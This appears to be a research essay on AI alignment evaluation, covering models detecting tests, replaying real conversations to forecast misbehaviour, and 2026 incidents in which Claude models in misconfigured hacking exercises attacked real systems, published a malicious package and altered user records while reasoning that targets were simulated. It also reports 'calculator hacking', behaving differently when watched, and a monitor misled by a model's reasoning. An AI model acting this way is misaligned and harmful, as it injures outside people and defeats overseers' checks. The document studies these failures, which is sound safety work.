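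Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) encountered this in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research, while another model wrote the users' messages and the tool outputs. To make the setup realistic, they copied the tools and message format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

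The researchers checked the simulation's realism by running tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code through it and asking models to tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The simulated setting was therefore convincing, but the models could still identify the sabotage scenarios as tests, and often gave the high stakes as their reason.

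Some models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Across the scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but this result would be more reassuring if no model had raised the possibility of a test.

The researchers point out that suspicion caused by the task might not spoil a test. If the same tasks came up in real use, the models would be just as suspicious, so the test would still predict their behaviour. This seems right, but it worsens the problem of the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent meets 999 staged emergencies for every real one and can't tell them apart. If it assigns "test" a probability of 99.9% each time, it will be perfectly calibrated but almost certain of the wrong answer in the real emergency, which is the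 kind of mistake at issue in the Claude incidents. Each emergency that an auditor stages raises the correct probability of "test". Better calibration can't prevent harm in the real emergency. If a reckless action earns 1 point in a test, the agent will refrain only if it counts that harm as more than 999 points.

Auditors can make their tests look somewhat more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditing model drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and picks the most realistic one. The paper reports how often the tested model rated a finished test as more realistic than a real transcript, which would be 50% of the time if it couldn't tell them apart. The method raised this rate from 10% to 26% for Claude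 Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

Making the tests more realistic also lowered the stakes. The refined tests strayed further from their instructions and became gentler and more gradual. GPT-5.5 behaved less worryingly in them, apparently because they no longer recreated the conditions that had triggered its drastic steps. In the original tests, it had taken steps such as emailing a regulator when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic versions never combined those three conditions. An auditor who looked only at the scores might have concluded that GPT-5.5 was safer than the cruder tests suggested, when Ahlqvist and colleagues had in effect stopped testing for the problem.

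### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test a new model on real conversations instead of simulated ones. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves. The counts serve as a forecast, which the developer can check after release.

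This largely removes the signs of a test. When GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts were tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from every conventional kind of test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The researchers also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment and how often it discussed the oversight process. On all three measures, rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In conventional tests, the rates of reasoning about oversight differed from those in real use by factors of 7 to 630.

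These figures come close to directly measuring whether a model can tell tests from real use, because the researchers knew which transcripts were tests. But how often a flag is correct depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a model flags 99% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations. If 1% of all the conversations it sees are tests, only about 16% of the ones it flags will be tests. If half are tests, about 95% will be. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which base rate the model is using, and a copy of the model that reads a finished transcript may judge differently from an agent in the middle of a task.

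The forecasts were good but uneven. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of misbehaviour and model release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also covered. Those tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming no change, because many rates barely changed.

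The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

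Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and networks that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of earlier tool use and read-only network services. Given pairs of real and simulated endings, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

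Outsiders can try a version of this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly accurate given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, but nobody has shown that a public collection would work as well for agents as it does for chats.

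### Situations that have never occurred

Replay can reveal new behaviour in old situations. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later used that model to replay older conversations, their automated audit detected it. The behaviour was fairly common, so this result provides little evidence about whether the audit would detect a rare one.

Replaying old conversations can't test a model in a situation that no user has ever been in. If a developer gives an agent control of a company's payments for the first time, no earlier conversation will show how it handles them. Williams and colleagues say that even skewed sampling would fail if old conversations don't reveal the risks of a new ability. They also say that their results, which come from a series of similar models, aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

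As a compromise, an auditor could slightly alter real conversations. For example, the auditor could take an ordinary maintenance session and add yesterday's customer orders to a database that the user had described as a practice copy. Nearly everything the agent saw would come from real use, so it would have less reason to suspect a test. The results of Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that avoiding suspicion would get harder as the added element became more dramatic. The auditor would also have to think of each change in advance.

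Even with a perfectly convincing alteration, an auditor would still be missing a term in the formula for the overall failure rate. Replayed conversations occur in roughly the same proportions as in real use, so the auditor can estimate the shares W_k from them. For a situation that has never occurred, the auditor can estimate r_k, the rate at which the agent would fail in it, but cannot estimate W_k from past use.

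## A case in which models misjudged whether their surroundings were real

Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its bounds. In 2026 the company discovered that a configuration mistake had put Claude models through several exercises much like this.

### Four exercises with an open internet connection

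The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find secret information (the flag) on another machine in a fictional setting. Anthropic ran them to measure its models' capabilities, so it left out the cyber safeguards that its released products have, though the models had been through their usual safety training. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it didn't tell them which systems were off limits. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Nothing blocked the models' access to the internet, and Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that they had not escaped.

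Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How the run ended |
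|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took and altered user records at a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding (in the run studied most closely) |
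| Internal research model | Broke into a company's system after its own target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

At the start of a run, a model could reasonably have been nearly certain that everything was simulated. Models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But a well-calibrated agent would not have stayed certain for long. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 23,500 that a system is real, then finds independent clues as strong as the customer log in the first section, each 20 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. Three such clues would raise the probability that the system is real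 to 25%, and a fourth would raise it to 87%. The Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, most of them on the real internet.

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had mistaken the real systems for parts of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It called the false belief arguably reasonable, since the prompt had ruled out internet access and such exercises often contain realistic details. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning.

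Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet it was using was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections and because the systems showed the year as 2026. Mythos 5 presumably learned mostly from text written before 2026, which would make the correct date look like a mistake. If so, part of its prior came from the cutoff date of its training text.

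Some readers objected at the time that a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it believes. By the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it suspected motivated reasoning, though it also blamed the test setup. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. It now identified both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

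### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly made that judgment about only three outputs, or about 1%. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not consider whether the other 27% were real.

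The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies were answering a direct question and nobody had told them they were in a simulation. A Bayesian with a strong prior could agree that an output looked real and still think it probably came from a simulation, but would become less sure as such outputs accumulated. Mythos 5 became more sure. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

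Some of the changes in the model's answers happened without any new evidence. Twice during the run, a summary replaced the long record of the model's earlier work. After the second replacement, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped to about 40%. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of answers) than when they asked it as an ordinary question (13%).

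In one exchange, the researchers asked for the probability that the target was a real outside system, and Mythos 5 answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less. The question gave the model no new evidence about the target, so Bayes' rule gives no reason for the change. The 5% estimate also made going ahead harder to justify. If finishing the exercise is worth 1 point, going ahead at 5% makes sense only if the harm from attacking a real system is less than 19 points. When challenged in this way after admitting some possibility of harm, the model declared the environment certainly simulated in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

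### Whether the belief controlled the actions

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence, while another Claude model simulated the tools' responses. In reruns that began just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, whether the researchers had added signs of reality, signs of simulation or nothing. In reruns that began earlier, before it had done anything harmful, it acted outside the exercise between 74% and 89% of the time in all three conditions.

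"Might be real" covers a wide range of probabilities. A model whose estimate rose from 1% to 20% could write those words every time and still be below the point where it would stop. But when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued on its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

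A reminder of the exercise's limits also worked, but its effect weakened within a few turns. The researchers inserted an instruction to leave alone any system not named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when this instruction was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity overrode the instruction, and calls this momentum. Giving less weight to older text, as the small models in the coin experiments did, would produce much the same results.

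The researchers also looked for unstated doubts in the model's activations. One tool turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description suggested that something was real, although the nearby text contained no such doubt. Another tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. With it, the researchers found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, versus 8.2% in comparable sentences.

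These results are weak. The tool that writes the descriptions can produce false ones, and the 19% figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for a run that really was simulated. The descriptions also mentioned rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that this may only be an accurate description of the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

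### Weighing the explanations

The prompt almost certainly contributed. It contained a false statement from people the model had reason to trust, and realistic details are poor evidence against a good enough replica. If one exercise in 1,000 used a perfect copy of the internet, no amount of realistic detail could raise the probability that the surroundings were real above about 4%. But a copy good enough for this run would have needed working email providers, payment services and a software repository, with strangers' computers installing packages from it. It's hard to believe anyone would build all that for one exercise. The timing also counts against this explanation, because the prompt's influence should have been strongest at the start, yet that was when Mythos 5 most often wrote that its actions might have real effects.

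A separate incident makes it harder to blame a false prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it targeted the maintainer of a public software project and described the people involved as personas.

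Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it was not asked and carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

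The same researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such tools keep these files too. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the surroundings were simulated, whereas simple confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, because less capable Claude models made fewer of them.

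This is good evidence of biased reading, and it also suggests that Mythos 5 gave little weight to harm. It wasn't completely indifferent, since a plain enough statement usually stopped it. Most likely, the prompt and training led the model to start by assuming that its surroundings were simulated, and it then favoured whatever reading let it finish the task. Because it also gave little weight to harm, it needed near-certainty before it would stop. Momentum may have strengthened both tendencies, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. An observer who inferred a prior from the model's actions alone would have attributed all of this to the model's beliefs, because choices alone can't separate belief from utility.

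### Models that went wrong in other ways

Unlike Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 usually judged correctly that the target was real. When Anthropic asked it during the attack whether the target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission. When asked to assign probabilities to three possibilities, it gave an average of 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

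Evidence about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour, but evidence that the system was real did not. The model engaged with the company's system in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when a record showed that the business had existed for years. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, nearly all of it only reading, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model questioned ownership or permission unprompted in just 1.5% of reruns, though it always conceded that nobody had granted permission when the researchers asked who had. Opus 4.7 would have passed an audit that tested only whether it could tell real systems from simulated ones.

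The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the targets as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic has studied this case less closely and finds it less worrying, partly because the model tried to abandon the task eight times but failed because of a faulty command.

The internal research model did test whether the internet was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens to do so after its target shut down. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It judged that 31% of its evidence pointed to a real system, while fresh copies of the model judged that 66% did. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

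In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that this model stopped once it recognised a real company. But in reruns from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its stated belief seemed to matter. When its reasoning was made to start with a statement that the company was real, the figure rose to 100%, and when the statement was that everything was simulated, it fell to zero. When the researchers offered a way to give up without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target. Allowing it to report that the task was impossible might have prevented much of the harm.

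### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single origin for the biased reasoning. Its researchers note that many training environments are simulations, so models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks, and in some the intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that the websites were fake. The behaviour became rarer during training, so training doesn't appear to have rewarded it directly.

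This gives some support to the earlier conjecture about agents that practise only on simulated, solvable tasks. Better support comes from tasks that Anthropic deliberately made impossible, and which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5. It left them out of the final model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained from the same midpoint with a wider range of such alignment tasks averaged about 2.8.

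Prompts are easier to change than training. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if a faulty setup leaves the model with internet access, whereas the old wording would then give the model false evidence about where it is.

### Newer models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises to compare Mythos 5 with its successors. Järviniemi and colleagues separately ran 100 simulated scenarios based on the UK incident.

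| Behaviour in simulated tests | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

The newer models clearly behave better in these tests, but it's uncertain how much better they would behave on a real network. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. When the researchers had Opus 5 continue the original transcripts, it always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never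 at the point where the internal research model began to attack its neighbours.

Järviniemi and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

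### Limits of the evidence and outside views

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in each of its methods. Written reasoning leaves things out, and answers to follow-up questions depend on how the questions are worded. Edited reruns start from a transcript in which the model may already have misbehaved. Other language models did most of the grading, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than individual percentages. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

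Biased reasoning can also mislead an automated auditor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* blames the evaluation supply chain more than the models, because the same partner had built all four exercises. Proper isolation would have prevented these break-ins, as Anthropic agrees. But poor isolation doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved much worse than other Claude models in the same simulated tests, or why it also attacked outsiders in the UK institute's tests.

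Most of the evidence on the four incidents still comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The UK institute is also giving METR its transcripts for independent review. Neither Anthropic's assessments nor the institute's study includes any findings from METR.
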